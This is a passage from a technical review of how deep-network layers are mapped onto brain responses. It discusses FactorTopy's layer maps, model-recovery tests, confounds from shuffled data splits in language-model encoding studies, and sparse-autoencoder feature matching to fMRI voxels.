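One way to avoid the problem is to report each layer's contribution to the prediction, wᵢ · ωᵢₗhᵢₗ, instead of the layer weights. In the example with one shared channel, layer 1 contributes 0.6 and layer 2 contributes 0.2, both before and after the change. A researcher could measure how much each layer's contribution varies across photographs and colour the voxel by the layer whose contribution varies most.

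This would not solve the problem of duplicated features. If the transformed features of layers 5 and 6 are nearly the same, weight can shift from one layer to the other for a single voxel with almost no effect on the model's predictions, but the contributions and odds ratios would change. Two large contributions can also have opposite signs and mostly cancel out, so neither would show how useful its layer is.

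Another option is to fit a separate model for each layer and compare their scores. With only one layer, the layer weight is always 1, and the channel weights absorb any change of scale. Duplicated layers would receive equal scores, which fairly describes the evidence. Yang and colleagues found that the layer weights matched single-layer scores, which is some reassurance about the scale, although this check used only class tokens. Repeating it with the patch tokens and the choice of location would test the V1 part of the map.

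### Replacing the brain with a known network

The rescaling concerns the weights within one model, whereas model recovery tests whether the score can identify the right model among several candidates. Nobody knows which model is right for a brain, so researchers replace the brain with an artificial network and check whether the method identifies that network.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested regression in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They first used the Brain-Score benchmark to compare networks of very different designs with recordings from macaque monkeys. The networks had very similar scores, with standard deviations across networks of 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for the inferior temporal cortex. V1 was the exception, and the best networks there had known properties of V1 built in. The similar scores elsewhere could mean that the networks are equally good models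 of the brain, or that the method can't be used to distinguish them.

To separate these explanations, Han and colleagues used six networks:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole image
- CORnet-S, which is recurrent, meaning that it feeds activations back into earlier computations
- ViT-B/32, a vision transformer
- MLP-Mixer-B/16, which alternates between combining information across patches and across channels

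Each network in turn served as the target, standing in for the brain. The researchers showed it 3,200 images of synthetic objects and recorded 3,000 units from a layer. They used ridge regression to predict these units from each layer of the candidate networks, and scored each candidate by the median correlation for its best layer. The candidates included a network of the same design as the target, usually with different weights because its training had started from different random numbers.

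This test is much easier than comparing networks with a brain, because the activations contained no noise and the correct design was always among the candidates. The correct design scored highest for most target layers, but a different design scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, CORnet-S could score highest when the target was ResNet18. CORnet-S has recurrent connections and ResNet18 does not, so a neuroscientist who saw the same result for a brain area might wrongly conclude that the area relies on recurrent connections. In other cases, the correct design scored highest, but its lead was not statistically significant.

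Han and colleagues also measure how clearly a method singles out the correct design, using an "identifiability index":

index = (score of correct design − average score of the others) / (score of correct design + average score of the others)

If the correct design scores 0.9 and the others average 0.8, the index is 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06. Both scores are high, but they provide little basis for choosing between the designs. The index also varied with the type of image, so the choice of images can affect which model appears to be right.

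They repeated the test with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure closely related to RSA. CKA compares the pattern of similarities between images in two networks without fitting any weights. Rotating the units does not change the score, but stretching some features more than others does. The correct design scored highest for every target they tested, although some wrong designs came close.

That result applies only when the correct design is one of the candidates. Han and colleagues also compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with target networks. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) summarizes this work and reports that CKA did not separate the two families well when the target's own design was missing, while regression was somewhat less likely to choose the wrong family. Comparisons with the brain are closer to this case,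 since no available network is a copy of the human visual cortex.

These tests compare networks, whereas FactorTopy chooses between the layers of one network. An earlier experiment by Kornblith and colleagues, also summarised by Avitan and Golan, is closer to FactorTopy's task. It compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested whether each method matched a layer in one network to the same layer in another. CKA succeeded, while linear encoding models and another method with fitted weights failed. But the researchers did not test the fitted methods on new data, so overfitting may explain the failure. FactorTopy avoids that particular problem because its scores come from photographs outside the training set.

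### Model recovery with simulated human judgements

Avitan and Golan wanted a test with a realistic amount of noise. They used behaviour because brain noise is hard to simulate realistically, since errors are correlated across voxels or neurons. Their results therefore apply to predicting human judgements, not brain responses.

The judgements come from a large online experiment in which people saw three pictures of objects and chose the odd one out. The pictures were drawn from a set of 1,854. To predict the choices, Avitan and Golan took the final representational layer of a vision network and applied a linear transformation W to its activations X. The similarity S between two pictures is the product of their transformed activations, multiplied unit by unit and added up. For pictures a, b and c, the probability that a person chooses c is

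P(c) = exp(Sₐᵦ/T) / [exp(Sₐᵦ/T) + exp(Sₐ꜀/T) + exp(Sᵦ꜀/T)]

where the subscripts name the pair of pictures, with β standing for b. The more alike a and b are, the more likely c is to be the odd one out. The temperature T determines how random the choices are. With similarities of 2 for a and b, 1 for a and c, and 0 for b and c, and a temperature of 1, the model chooses c about 67% of the time, b 24% and a 9%.

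The researchers fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgements. They then adjusted T so that each model's simulated choices were as variable as people's. One person's choice matched the most common choice of the others 67.8% of the time.

Each fitted model in turn generated artificial judgements. All 20 networks, including the one that had generated the judgements, started with a new transformation and learned to predict them. Recovery succeeded if the network that had generated the data also made the best predictions for new pictures. The researchers did this 30 times for each of the 20 networks, giving 600 simulations for each amount of data. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

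Recovery improved as the number of judgements grew from 400 to several million, but it levelled off below 80%. Even with millions of judgements and the right network among the candidates, the wrong network was the best predictor in more than one simulation in five. The errors were also systematic. With 4.2 million training judgements, some networks tended to predict best even when another network had generated the data, while others tended to be outperformed even on their own data. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would probably not remove this bias.

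Part of the reason is the flexibility of the fit. Avitan and Golan compared four ways of predicting the human judgements. For a layer with 768 units, the number of weights to fit would be as follows:

| Transformation | What it can do | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| none | use the original activations | 0 |
| diagonal | strengthen or weaken each unit | 768 |
| rectangular | combine the units into 10 new features | 7,680 |
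| full | combine the units into 768 new features | 589,824 |

They report a sharp trade-off. More flexible transformations predict people's choices better but make the networks harder to tell apart, because the transformation can change each network's similarities between pictures to fit the data. Recovery errors were linked mainly to how much the transformation had changed these similarities, and also to the number of independent directions in which the transformed activations varied.

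These findings show that good predictions on new data, realistic noise and a very large dataset do not guarantee the right answer. They do not give an error rate for FactorTopy, because the task, the noise and the fitted model differ, and the researchers were choosing between networks rather than layers. Inflexible comparisons may do better. Avitan and Golan cite work by Schütt and colleagues that used RSA without fitted weights on realistic fMRI data and correctly told cortical areas apart.

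A similar test for FactorTopy would be fairly simple, since the quicker version of the fit takes only 30 minutes. A researcher could take a vision transformer, generate artificial responses for V1 from layer 3 and for EBA from layer 9, and add enough noise to lower R² to its level in the real data. Fitting FactorTopy to these responses would show whether it maps each area to the layer that generated its responses. The researcher could then multiply all the activations in layer 3 by four and fit the model again. The scaling would not change the information in the layer, and the layer's transformation could undo it, so any consistent difference between the two maps would come from the fitting procedure. Yang and colleagues report neither test.

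### Choosing a mapping model

How serious these problems are depends on the purpose of the model. Ivanova and colleagues argue that researchers should choose a mapping model to suit their research goal, rather than use linear regression by default. They discuss three common reasons for using linear mappings: sets of features are easier to compare, the weights are easy to interpret, and the mappings resemble the way one brain area might read information from another. They think each reason holds only for some goals.

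If researchers only want to know whether a brain area contains information about something, they need predictions that are better than chance, and the form of the mapping doesn't matter. In the paper's example, finding that the primary visual cortex contains information about an imagined scene would be valuable even if the mapping were highly flexible and nonlinear. The freedoms described above would not affect such a result, because they leave the predictions unchanged.

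Interpreting the mapping is more demanding. Ivanova and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In the strict one, researchers read the individual weights, which requires a linear mapping and features that a person can describe in a few words, such as "faces" or "vertical lines". In the looser one, they interpret the features as a set, asking whether together they predict the brain responses. If a network layer and a brain area match up to a linear transformation, researchers may infer that similar pressures shaped both, even if they can't say what any single feature does.

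FactorTopy's layer maps fall between the two. Each layer is clearly identified by its number, but the features inside it have no clear names, and the conclusions depend on reading individual layer weights. The looser approach would measure how well each whole layer predicts the area, which means going back to fitting and scoring the layers separately.

Ivanova and colleagues also recommend estimating how complex a mapping is, instead of only classifying it as linear or nonlinear. FactorTopy's last step is a linear regression with 128 channel weights and a constant for each voxel, but the channels are also fitted to the brain data. If each transformation Bₗ is a plain matrix, fitting the channels for a 12-layer network with 768 channels adds 12 × 768 × 128 (about 1.2 million) weights, shared by all voxels. Describing FactorTopy as linear regression on a network's features would leave out the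 fitting of the channels.

Complexity also matters when each layer has its own model. Two layers can have the same number of channels, but the activations in one may vary in many more independent directions, which gives the regression more directions to combine when predicting brain responses. That layer could then score higher for V1 even if the other layer's representation were closer to V1's. A researcher could reduce each layer to the same number of principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, before comparing the scores. If the best layer changed with the number of components, the map would depend on that choice as well as on the network.

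## Confounds in the stimuli and the data splits

A brain-to-network mapping that has a single best solution can still predict new responses well for reasons that have little to do with the network's computation. The predictions may come from a confound, a simpler property of the stimulus or the recording that would produce the same result.

Researchers have tested this possibility most thoroughly with language models. Much of their work re-examines a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, who used 43 language models to predict brain responses to text. The best predictor was GPT2-XL, a 48-layer transformer trained to predict the next word. In one dataset, it accounted for all the variance not due to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better. Schrimpf and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that prediction shapes language comprehension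 in the brain. Even untrained transformers, with random weights, predicted brain responses surprisingly well. They took this as a sign that the transformer's design makes its computations more brain-like.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets behind these claims. Largely the same team extended the work to many more models in a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. The revised version appeared in *Nature Communications* as *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026).

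| Dataset | Participants | Stimuli | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | 10 | 168 passages of three or four sentences, read one sentence at a time | fMRI, one value per sentence |
| Fedorenko | 5 | 52 separate sentences, read one word at a time | electrodes on the brain's surface, one value per word |
| Blank | 5 | eight stories, heard | fMRI, one value every two seconds |

### How a shuffled split leaks information

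Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign samples to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage in the Pereira data could end up in both sets. A contiguous split keeps each passage within one set, so the test passages are new to the model.

A shuffled split leaks information if samples close together in time have similar features and their brain responses are alike for reasons other than the stimulus, such as slow changes in alertness or in the scanner's signal. The regression can then predict a test response from the training responses recorded around the same time. Language models usually produce similar features for neighbouring samples, because the input for each sentence includes the earlier sentences of the passage and because a passage tends to stay on one topic.

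For example, suppose a voxel responds as follows to three passages of three sentences:

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 7 |

A model has three features, which record only whether a sentence belongs to passage A, B or C. If it is trained on sentences 1 and 3 of each passage, it predicts the average of their responses for sentence 2, which gives 1 for A, 5 for B and 8 for C. The actual responses are 2, 4 and 9. The squared errors add up to 3, and the squared distances of the actual responses from their mean of 5 add up to 26, so R² is 1 − 3/26 = 0.88, even though the model has no information about the content of the sentences.

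With a contiguous split, the researcher might train the model on A and B and test it on C. The training data contain no sentence from C, so the model can only predict the average training response, 3, for all three sentences. Hadidi and colleagues measure R² against a model that always predicts the training average, so the score is 0.

They built a model of this kind for the real data, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). Each sample has its own feature, which is 1 for that sample and 0 for the rest. Smoothing then spreads part of this value to neighbouring samples in the same passage, sentence or story. For example, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might have values of 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on that passage's features, and 0 on all other features. They tried 48 amounts of smoothing, to match the 48 layers they could choose from in GPT2-XL.

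With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL did not predict significantly better than OASM in any of the three datasets. With contiguous splits, OASM's score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but remained significantly higher than OASM's.

Two models with similar scores could still predict different parts of the response. To measure the overlap, Hadidi and colleagues also fitted a regression with both sets of features and calculated

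share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both − R² of simple model) / R² of network

If the network scores 0.040, the simple model 0.030 and the two together 0.042, the network adds 0.012 to the simple model's score. This is 30% of the network's score, so the simple model accounts for the other 70%. With shuffled splits, OASM accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's score in the Pereira data, over 50% in the Fedorenko data and nearly all of it in the Blank data.

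Some of that shared variance may still be due to language. Sentences in the same passage are related in meaning as well as close in time, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets cannot separate the two. Even so, a shuffled split can't show that a language model predicts anything beyond what OASM does.

The leak also changes which layers seem to match the brain. In the Pereira data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the activations for the words in a sentence. A layer map based on the shuffled scores would have nearly reversed the correct one. But in the Fedorenko data, the two splits gave fairly similar results, with correlations between 0.52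 and 0.61.

With contiguous splits and the best way of extracting each model's activations, better next-word prediction also no longer went with higher brain scores among models that use context. The extraction method itself affected how models compared. One common method uses only the activations for the last token (a word or part of a word) of a sentence. With this method, models that process text from left to right scored significantly higher than models that use context from both sides in 51% of the comparisons on the Pereira data, but in fewer than 10% when the researchers averaged or summed the activations across tokens. The check of FactorTopy's layer weights that used only class tokens has a similar weakness, since a layer may hold the relevant information in other tokens.

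### What sentence length, position and words account for

Contiguous splits remove the leak, but a simple property of the stimulus can still predict responses to new passages. Feghhi and colleagues therefore began by predicting responses from sentence length and a sentence's position in its passage. They then added static word embeddings, which represent each word by the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Next, they added features for sentence structure and embeddings that distinguish the senses of a word, such as a computer mouse and the animal.

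To combine small and large sets of features, they used banded ridge regression, which gives each set its own penalty:

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ₁ × (squared weights on set 1) + λ₂ × (squared weights on set 2)

In ordinary ridge regression, a penalty strong enough to prevent overfitting with 1,600 activations would also shrink the single weight on sentence length. Separate penalties let the small feature set contribute fully, which makes the comparison fairer.

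The table shows how much of the trained GPT2-XL's score these features accounted for in the two Pereira experiments, using contiguous splits.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| plus static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The results were similar with GloVe, a set of static embeddings that does not come from a transformer. In the second experiment, length, position and static embeddings together predicted the responses slightly better than GPT2-XL did (R² of 0.040 versus 0.037).

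For the untrained version of GPT2-XL, sentence length and position alone accounted for 98.4% of the score in one experiment and 100% in the other. Feghhi and colleagues also explain how a network with random weights can carry this information. Its nonlinear function turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. If that average is 0.1 per token, the outputs add up to about 1 for a ten-token sentence and 2 for a twenty-token sentence, so the total reflects the sentence's length. The network also adds a fixed list of numbers to each token for its position in the text. Even when these lists are random, sentences at the same position in different passages get similar activations. Neither effect involves understanding language, so the untrained network's score is poor evidence that transformers are built like the brain.

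Hadidi and colleagues found similar results in all three datasets. Position, word rate (the number of words per sample) and GloVe accounted for over 85% of the trained GPT2-XL's score in the Pereira data. In the Fedorenko data, where every sample is a single word, position accounted for over 80%. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved predictions for only about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes. The main findings also held for three other language models, including one from the Llama family. For the untrained GPT2-XL, position and word rate accounted for over 98% in each dataset.

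In the Blank data, position and word rate accounted for nearly all of the trained model's score, but this means little because the score was close to zero. In their earlier analysis, Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT2-XL predicted none of the dataset's 60 brain regions better than chance, after correcting for the number of tests.

These percentages measure overlap but do not show which property the brain responds to. In the Fedorenko data, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, and the researchers who collected the data linked this rise to building the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words would predict the rise even if the brain were not counting anything. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that position may stand in for real linguistic processing, and that noise and small samples may put a large model at a disadvantage because the regression has to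 estimate many more weights.

The overlap is still a serious problem for someone trying to explain the network. A layer of GPT2-XL contains information about length, position, individual words and the relations between them. If its brain score comes mostly from length and individual words, the score can't justify saying the layer is where the network combines words into meanings.

### How far the criticism extends

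Nobody in this debate defends shuffled splits for such data. In his *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), Nastase calls the methodological criticism "unequivocally correct", but worries that readers will use it to dismiss the whole field. He lists studies from several laboratories that hold out a continuous stretch of the recording or a separate story. He also points out that many fMRI studies have controlled for word rate since at least 2016.

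Nastase argues that failing to reproduce a result in these three datasets does not refute it elsewhere. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also appeared in a study that recorded 100 people with fMRI and 95 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Another study found it in people who each listened to five hours of stories. The datasets used by Schrimpf and colleagues are much smaller, and two of them consist of short passages or isolated sentences, which may give a language model little context to use.

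The choice of brain areas may also matter. Schrimpf and colleagues selected voxels that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. This favours voxels with a consistently high response to language, whereas an encoding model needs responses that vary from one sentence to another. Nastase suggests that these voxels might be unusually easy to predict from simple features, though he says he does not know whether they are.

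Hadidi and colleagues are more careful about scope in the published version than in the preprint. They state that many studies avoid these errors and that their conclusions apply only to the three datasets. They identified only one study with shuffled splits among 28 language-encoding studies that used other data. They also corrected a smaller leak that Nastase had noticed in their analysis. The preprint standardised the features using the whole dataset, while the published version uses only the training set's mean and standard deviation.

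Confounds other than shuffled splits may be more widespread. Hadidi and colleagues cite a 2023 study of long stories that found a positional signal in the first 100 seconds of the recordings, so those seconds were removed from the test data. A contiguous split would not remove this kind of signal, because the signal appears at the start of every story.

Parra (2025) defends the earlier findings more directly in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*. Parra compared 19 language models with the responses of six people to 243 of the Pereira sentences. The controls were three transformers with a similar design and training task, but trained on proteins instead of text. Parra reports that the correspondence with the brain vanished for these models, which counts against the idea that any large trained transformer would predict the responses equally well.

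However, the protein control does not address the simpler explanation based on words, because a model trained on proteins lacks both the English word meanings that static embeddings provide and anything more sophisticated. Parra also set the models' position information to zero, which lowered brain scores by up to 0.4. Parra interprets this as evidence that word order matters, but the same drop would occur if the scores depended on a sentence's position in its passage. The scores also include the leak unless Parra's five 80/20 splits kept whole passages together. Adding length, position and static embeddings to the regression would better test whether the correspondence involves more than individual words.

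Another approach is to make a language model match the brain less well and measure which of its abilities get worse, as Merlin and Toneva (2026) do in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*.

### Stories in three languages

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used more natural material and avoided the leak. They analysed fMRI recordings of 49 English speakers, 35 Mandarin speakers and 28 French speakers, who each listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for over an hour and a half. The recordings were in nine parts, and they always held out a whole part for testing. They averaged the signal within each of 416 brain regions and predicted it from each layer of mBERT, a 12-layer transformer trained on many languages.

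The model predicted activity in a broad network of regions that overlapped substantially between the three languages. But FastText, a set of static word embeddings, predicted it at least as well in all three. The correlations were low across the brain, averaging at most 0.038 in any large network of regions.

Comparing FastText with mBERT does not isolate the effect of context, because the two models also differ in training and design. Yang, He and colleagues therefore also compared mBERT's last layer with its own input embeddings, using the English data. The last layer explained additional variance in 46 regions, about a tenth of the total, so context contributed something there. The input embeddings added nothing significant in any region. The model received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, so the comparison could not show any benefit of context from earlier sentences.

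In each language, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most regions, even though the activations changed steadily from layer to layer. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants, the best layer for each region usually stayed the same, with 88% to 92% agreement. Yet these preferences did not form a consistent progression from sensory to higher-level areas in the three languages. A layer map can therefore be reproducible within one dataset without revealing a general correspondence between the network's layers and the brain's hierarchy. FactorTopy's maps were consistent across different random starting points, but they may not reveal such a correspondence either.

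Yang, He and colleagues conclude that the correspondence is robust but "less informative" about shared mechanisms than researchers had assumed. They favor the explanation that much of the useful information concerns the meanings of words and survives from one layer to the next. Simpler properties could also contribute. The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound, although the models received only text. Words arrive together with speech sounds, so features summed over words may partly track the rate of speech. The researchers removed the effects of head movement and slow drift from the recordings, but this would not remove the effect of word rate.

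### A stricter set of controls

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), a single-author preprint, sets a much higher standard. Its framework, L-PACT, requires a language model to predict brain activity better than a baseline of simple features and the best of several control versions. The model must also reproduce the pattern of relations between parts of the brain. Removing a particular kind of information from the model must selectively worsen the matching predictions, and the result must be reasonably close to the agreement between repeated brain recordings.

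The controls include random features with the same number of dimensions, random features that change over time as smoothly as the real ones, and real activations shifted so that they no longer line up with the recording. Other controls shuffle the word order or swap the layer labels. Jia applied the tests to recordings from electrodes and magnetoencephalography. None of the 146 final comparisons passed, and L-PACT classified all of them as explained by controls.

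Jia also checked whether L-PACT could detect a match when one exists. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four requirements. In one dataset, brain recordings from one session reproduced the pattern of relations found in another session, but in a second dataset, recordings from different people did not. These results show that the tests can detect some kinds of structure, but not that they would detect a real match between a language model and a brain.

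The intermediate results make the outcome seem less dramatic. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons at the prediction stage had a positive correlation between the language model's predictions and the brain responses. Most of the models were therefore not predicting the responses at all, so there was little apparent alignment for the controls to explain. Other studies have predicted similar recordings successfully, so the problem may have been in the features or the processing.

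Comparing a model with the best of several controls also makes the test harder to pass than it looks. If a model and eight controls are equally good, the model will come first by chance in only one comparison in nine. Some controls also keep much of the original information. Shuffling the words in a text doesn't change which words it contains, so a model that fails to beat this control may still predict the brain through word meanings. Jia acknowledges that the controls may remove real effects of language, and that the results cover only six fairly small models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B.

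L-PACT is more useful as a list of tests than as a verdict on language models. Its layer control swaps the labels of the layers. If the score does not change, it is not evidence for matching a brain area to one layer rather than another.

### Which controls apply to images

FactorTopy's data are less vulnerable to the leak. Yang, Gee and Shi kept all viewings of a photograph in the same set, so the model was never tested on one it had trained on. Test and training trials were close together in the same sessions, but successive photographs were mostly unrelated. FactorTopy also received only the current image, so its features were not systematically similar for neighbouring trials. A model that also received the timing of each trial, as FactorTopy's competition-winning predecessor did, would be more vulnerable.

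Similar photographs can still appear on both sides of the split. A random division of COCO will put some pictures of surfers in the training set and others in the test set. The closest equivalent to holding out a whole passage would be to hold out every picture of one kind of scene, then check whether the map stays the same.

Sentence length and position, which accounted for the untrained GPT2-XL's score, have no direct counterpart in a vision transformer. Every photograph has the same number of patches and the same numbers marking their positions, so neither can explain why a voxel responds more to one photograph than to another. Three other controls are more suitable.

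**Low-level image statistics** include brightness, contrast and the orientation of edges. Allen and colleagues' edge filters explained a substantial part of the responses in areas V1 to V4. How this affects a map depends on the label it gives a layer. If edge filters account for a layer's match with V1, that supports labeling the matching part of the layer "edge detection", although features much simpler than the network's would then also predict V1. But if contrast and edges account for a layer's match with FFA, the label "faces" would be unjustified.

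**Object categories** play a role similar to that of static word embeddings. Researchers could use COCO's annotations to list which of its 80 object categories each photograph contains, and predict the brain responses from this list alone. The presence of a person might account for much of the match with both FFA and EBA, since in several networks FactorTopy's predictions for these areas relied on the same group of channels. A list of objects would probably not explain everything, because the relations between the things in a picture also seem to matter. *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* compared brain responses to the same collection of photographs with language-model embeddings of their captions. In every region tested, embeddings of whole captions matched the brain better than the average of the embeddings of their separate words.

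**Untrained networks** show how much of a score or map comes from a network's design. A vision transformer with random weights still passes on information about each patch's brightness and contrast, and its later layers still mix this across the image, so FactorTopy could find some order in its layers. If an untrained 12-layer transformer had a hierarchy slope of 0.3, most of the ImageNet classifier's slope of 0.39 could come from the design rather than from learning to classify objects.

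We can't tell from Yang, Gee and Shi's published comparisons how much these simpler explanations contribute. The 18 transformers and the image generator were all trained networks, and the alternative models that the researchers rebuilt all used CLIP's activations. The closest to an untrained control is the smallest CLIP, whose R² rose from 0.083 to 0.117 with ten times as much training data. Training therefore contributes to the score, but we still don't know how much of the 0.083 a network with random weights would achieve.

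Scoring brain regions separately may also hide differences between models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) reports that vision models that seem to match a given region equally well differ sharply in how well they reproduce the pattern of similarities between regions.

A direct test of the layer map would add edge filters and object categories to FactorTopy as a separate set of features, fit everything together, and draw the map from what the network's layers add to the prediction. If EBA still mapped to CLIP's last layers, the match would involve more than the presence of a body in the photograph. If it didn't, the colours in the original map would mostly show which layers make it easiest to decode a property that COCO's annotators had already labelled.

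## Mappings that fit fewer parameters

When regression weights are free to vary, several different maps can get the same score, so an obvious remedy is to fit fewer weights. Some researchers pick one network feature for each voxel from a list they prepared without brain data. Others compare the network with the brain without fitting anything. Both approaches reduce the regression's influence on the result, but a simpler property of the photographs can still produce a match.

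### Matching sparse features to voxels

*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called SAE-BrainMap to match single features to single voxels. A later version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *SAEs-BrainMap*. The features come from sparse autoencoders, in the hope that each will stand for one recognisable thing, which a network's original units often don't.

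Mao and colleagues train one autoencoder for each layer, using only the network's activations for the ImageNet photographs. The input A is the layer's class token, a list of 768 numbers in a 12-layer transformer. (For SAM they use the average of the patch tokens.) An encoder turns it into a longer list of feature activations,

Z = ReLU(WA + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the class token from the features with the same weights, Â = WᵀZ. Training minimises

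‖Â − A‖² + α‖Z‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt class token. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once. α (here 0.00086) sets the balance between the two terms. Each layer has 12,288 features, 16 times the length of the class token, and the whole network has 147,456.

The brain data come in only at the next step. The researchers run the photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset through the network, standardise each feature's values and each voxel's responses across photographs, and calculate the cosine similarity M between the two. For standardised values this is the ordinary correlation. The matching rule is

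feature for voxel x in layer j = the y with the largest Mʲ(x, y)

layer for voxel x = the j whose best feature has the largest Mʲ(x, y)

If a voxel's best correlations are 0.12 in layer 3, 0.21 in layer 9 and 0.20 in layer 10, the map shows layer 9.

Mao and colleagues leave out the ReLU when they calculate these correlations, so each feature is a weighted sum of the class token's channels plus a constant. Each match is therefore still a linear encoding model, but its weights come from a fixed list of 147,456 candidates, and the researchers use the brain data only to choose among them.

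This removes one of the problems with FactorTopy's layer weights. Multiplying a feature's values by four does not change its correlation with a voxel, so a layer cannot be matched to more voxels just because its outputs are larger. Scale still indirectly affects the features, however. Doubling a layer's activations quadruples the reconstruction error but only doubles the sparsity penalty, so the same α produces less sparse features in layers with larger activations.

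Duplicated features remain a problem. If layers 9 and 10 contain nearly the same feature, the mapping assigns the voxel to the layer whose feature correlates slightly better with it. With 9,000 photographs and two features that correlate with each other at 0.9, the difference between their correlations with a voxel has a standard error of about 0.005. A difference of 0.002 would be within the noise, but the map would still show a single layer.

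### What selection alone would produce

The highest similarity that Mao and colleagues report is 0.76, for one voxel in one of the eight participants. This is supposed to be the maximum over six networks, but the highest value they list for any single network is 0.644. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the maximum includes a network they do not list.

The average over all voxels and participants is more informative. The best match has an average correlation of 0.233 for the CLIP transformer, and 0.243 if each voxel's match can come from any of the six networks. A correlation of 0.233 means the feature accounts for about 5% of the variance in the voxel's responses (0.233² ≈ 0.054).

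Choosing the best of 147,456 features would give a positive correlation even if none of them had anything to do with the voxel. Across n photographs, the correlation between two unrelated lists of numbers varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.0105 for the roughly 9,000 photographs that only one participant saw. The largest of 147,456 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best unrelated feature would therefore reach about

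4.5 × 0.0105 ≈ 0.05

Real features overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. Picking the best pair from many cannot explain the maximum either, because even the best of ten billion unrelated feature-voxel pairs would reach only about 0.07.

Mao and colleagues score the matches on the same photographs they used to choose them, and their preprint reports no test on held-out photographs. The calculation puts a rough limit of about 0.05 on how much this selection can add to the scores, so the CLIP average should stay above roughly 0.18 on new photographs. Anyone could check this, because the code and trained autoencoders for *SAEs-BrainMap* are public.

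Unrelated features are also a very weak baseline. Random weighted sums of the network's own channels would be a stricter one. Suppose a layer's activations vary equally in 100 independent directions, and the best possible weighted sum correlates with a voxel at 0.3. The best of 12,288 random weighted sums would then correlate with it at about 0.11, without any sparse autoencoder. The preprint does not include this control, so its results do not show how much the sparse features contribute.

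*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models. About 16,000 sparse features predicted brain responses better than principal components did (r = 0.285 versus 0.251), but not significantly better than the answers to about 100 human-readable questions about the text (r = 0.278). The sparse features do divide the content more finely than the questions.

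### A shared confound

A confound can easily produce an average of 0.24, though chance cannot. Suppose a voxel's responses and a feature's values each have a correlation of 0.5 with the photograph's contrast and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Fixing the features in advance does not prevent this.

One of the preprint's results might be an example. The feature that best matched a food-selective region also closely matched the early visual cortex. Mao and colleagues suggest that recognising food requires a lot of low-level information. But pictures of food may differ from other pictures in colour, texture or camera distance, and a feature that responded to those differences would match both areas.

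Researchers can include control predictors alongside sparse features, as with any other features. Lepori et al. (2026) model brain responses to language using sparse features in place of a language model's activations, and include surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, as a separate predictor. For responses to photographs, contrast and COCO's object labels could serve as controls.

Mao and colleagues provide better evidence for what the matched features do inside the network. They took the features in CLIP's last layer that best matched five high-level areas and found the pictures in other collections that activated them most. The top five pictures showed faces for FFA, bodies for EBA, and scenes, words and food for the other three areas. They used the brain data to search through thousands of features, and the pictures as a separate check on the result. The check could fail,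 and it did in the last layers of MAE and SAM, where the features matched to the areas for bodies, scenes and words responded to simpler visual properties instead.

Five pictures show little about a feature's weaker responses, and a researcher may see a theme that is not there. *SAEs-BrainMap* uses a less subjective check, in which CLIP compares text descriptions with the pictures that most activate the 100 best-matching features for each region. It is also more cautious than the preprint, claiming only that some features appear to respond to the same kinds of things as the high-level brain regions.

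### Agreement with other maps

Mao and colleagues compare their results with those of ordinary regression. The third column of the table below shows how similarly the two methods group the voxels. Every voxel has a list of weights from its chosen sparse feature and another from a linear regression on the same layer. The researchers calculate how much the lists from each method differ between every pair of voxels, and then correlate the two sets of differences. This is RSA with voxels in place of stimuli. The last two columns compare their layer maps with FactorTopy's and with maps that assign each voxel to the layer whose separate regression predicts it best.

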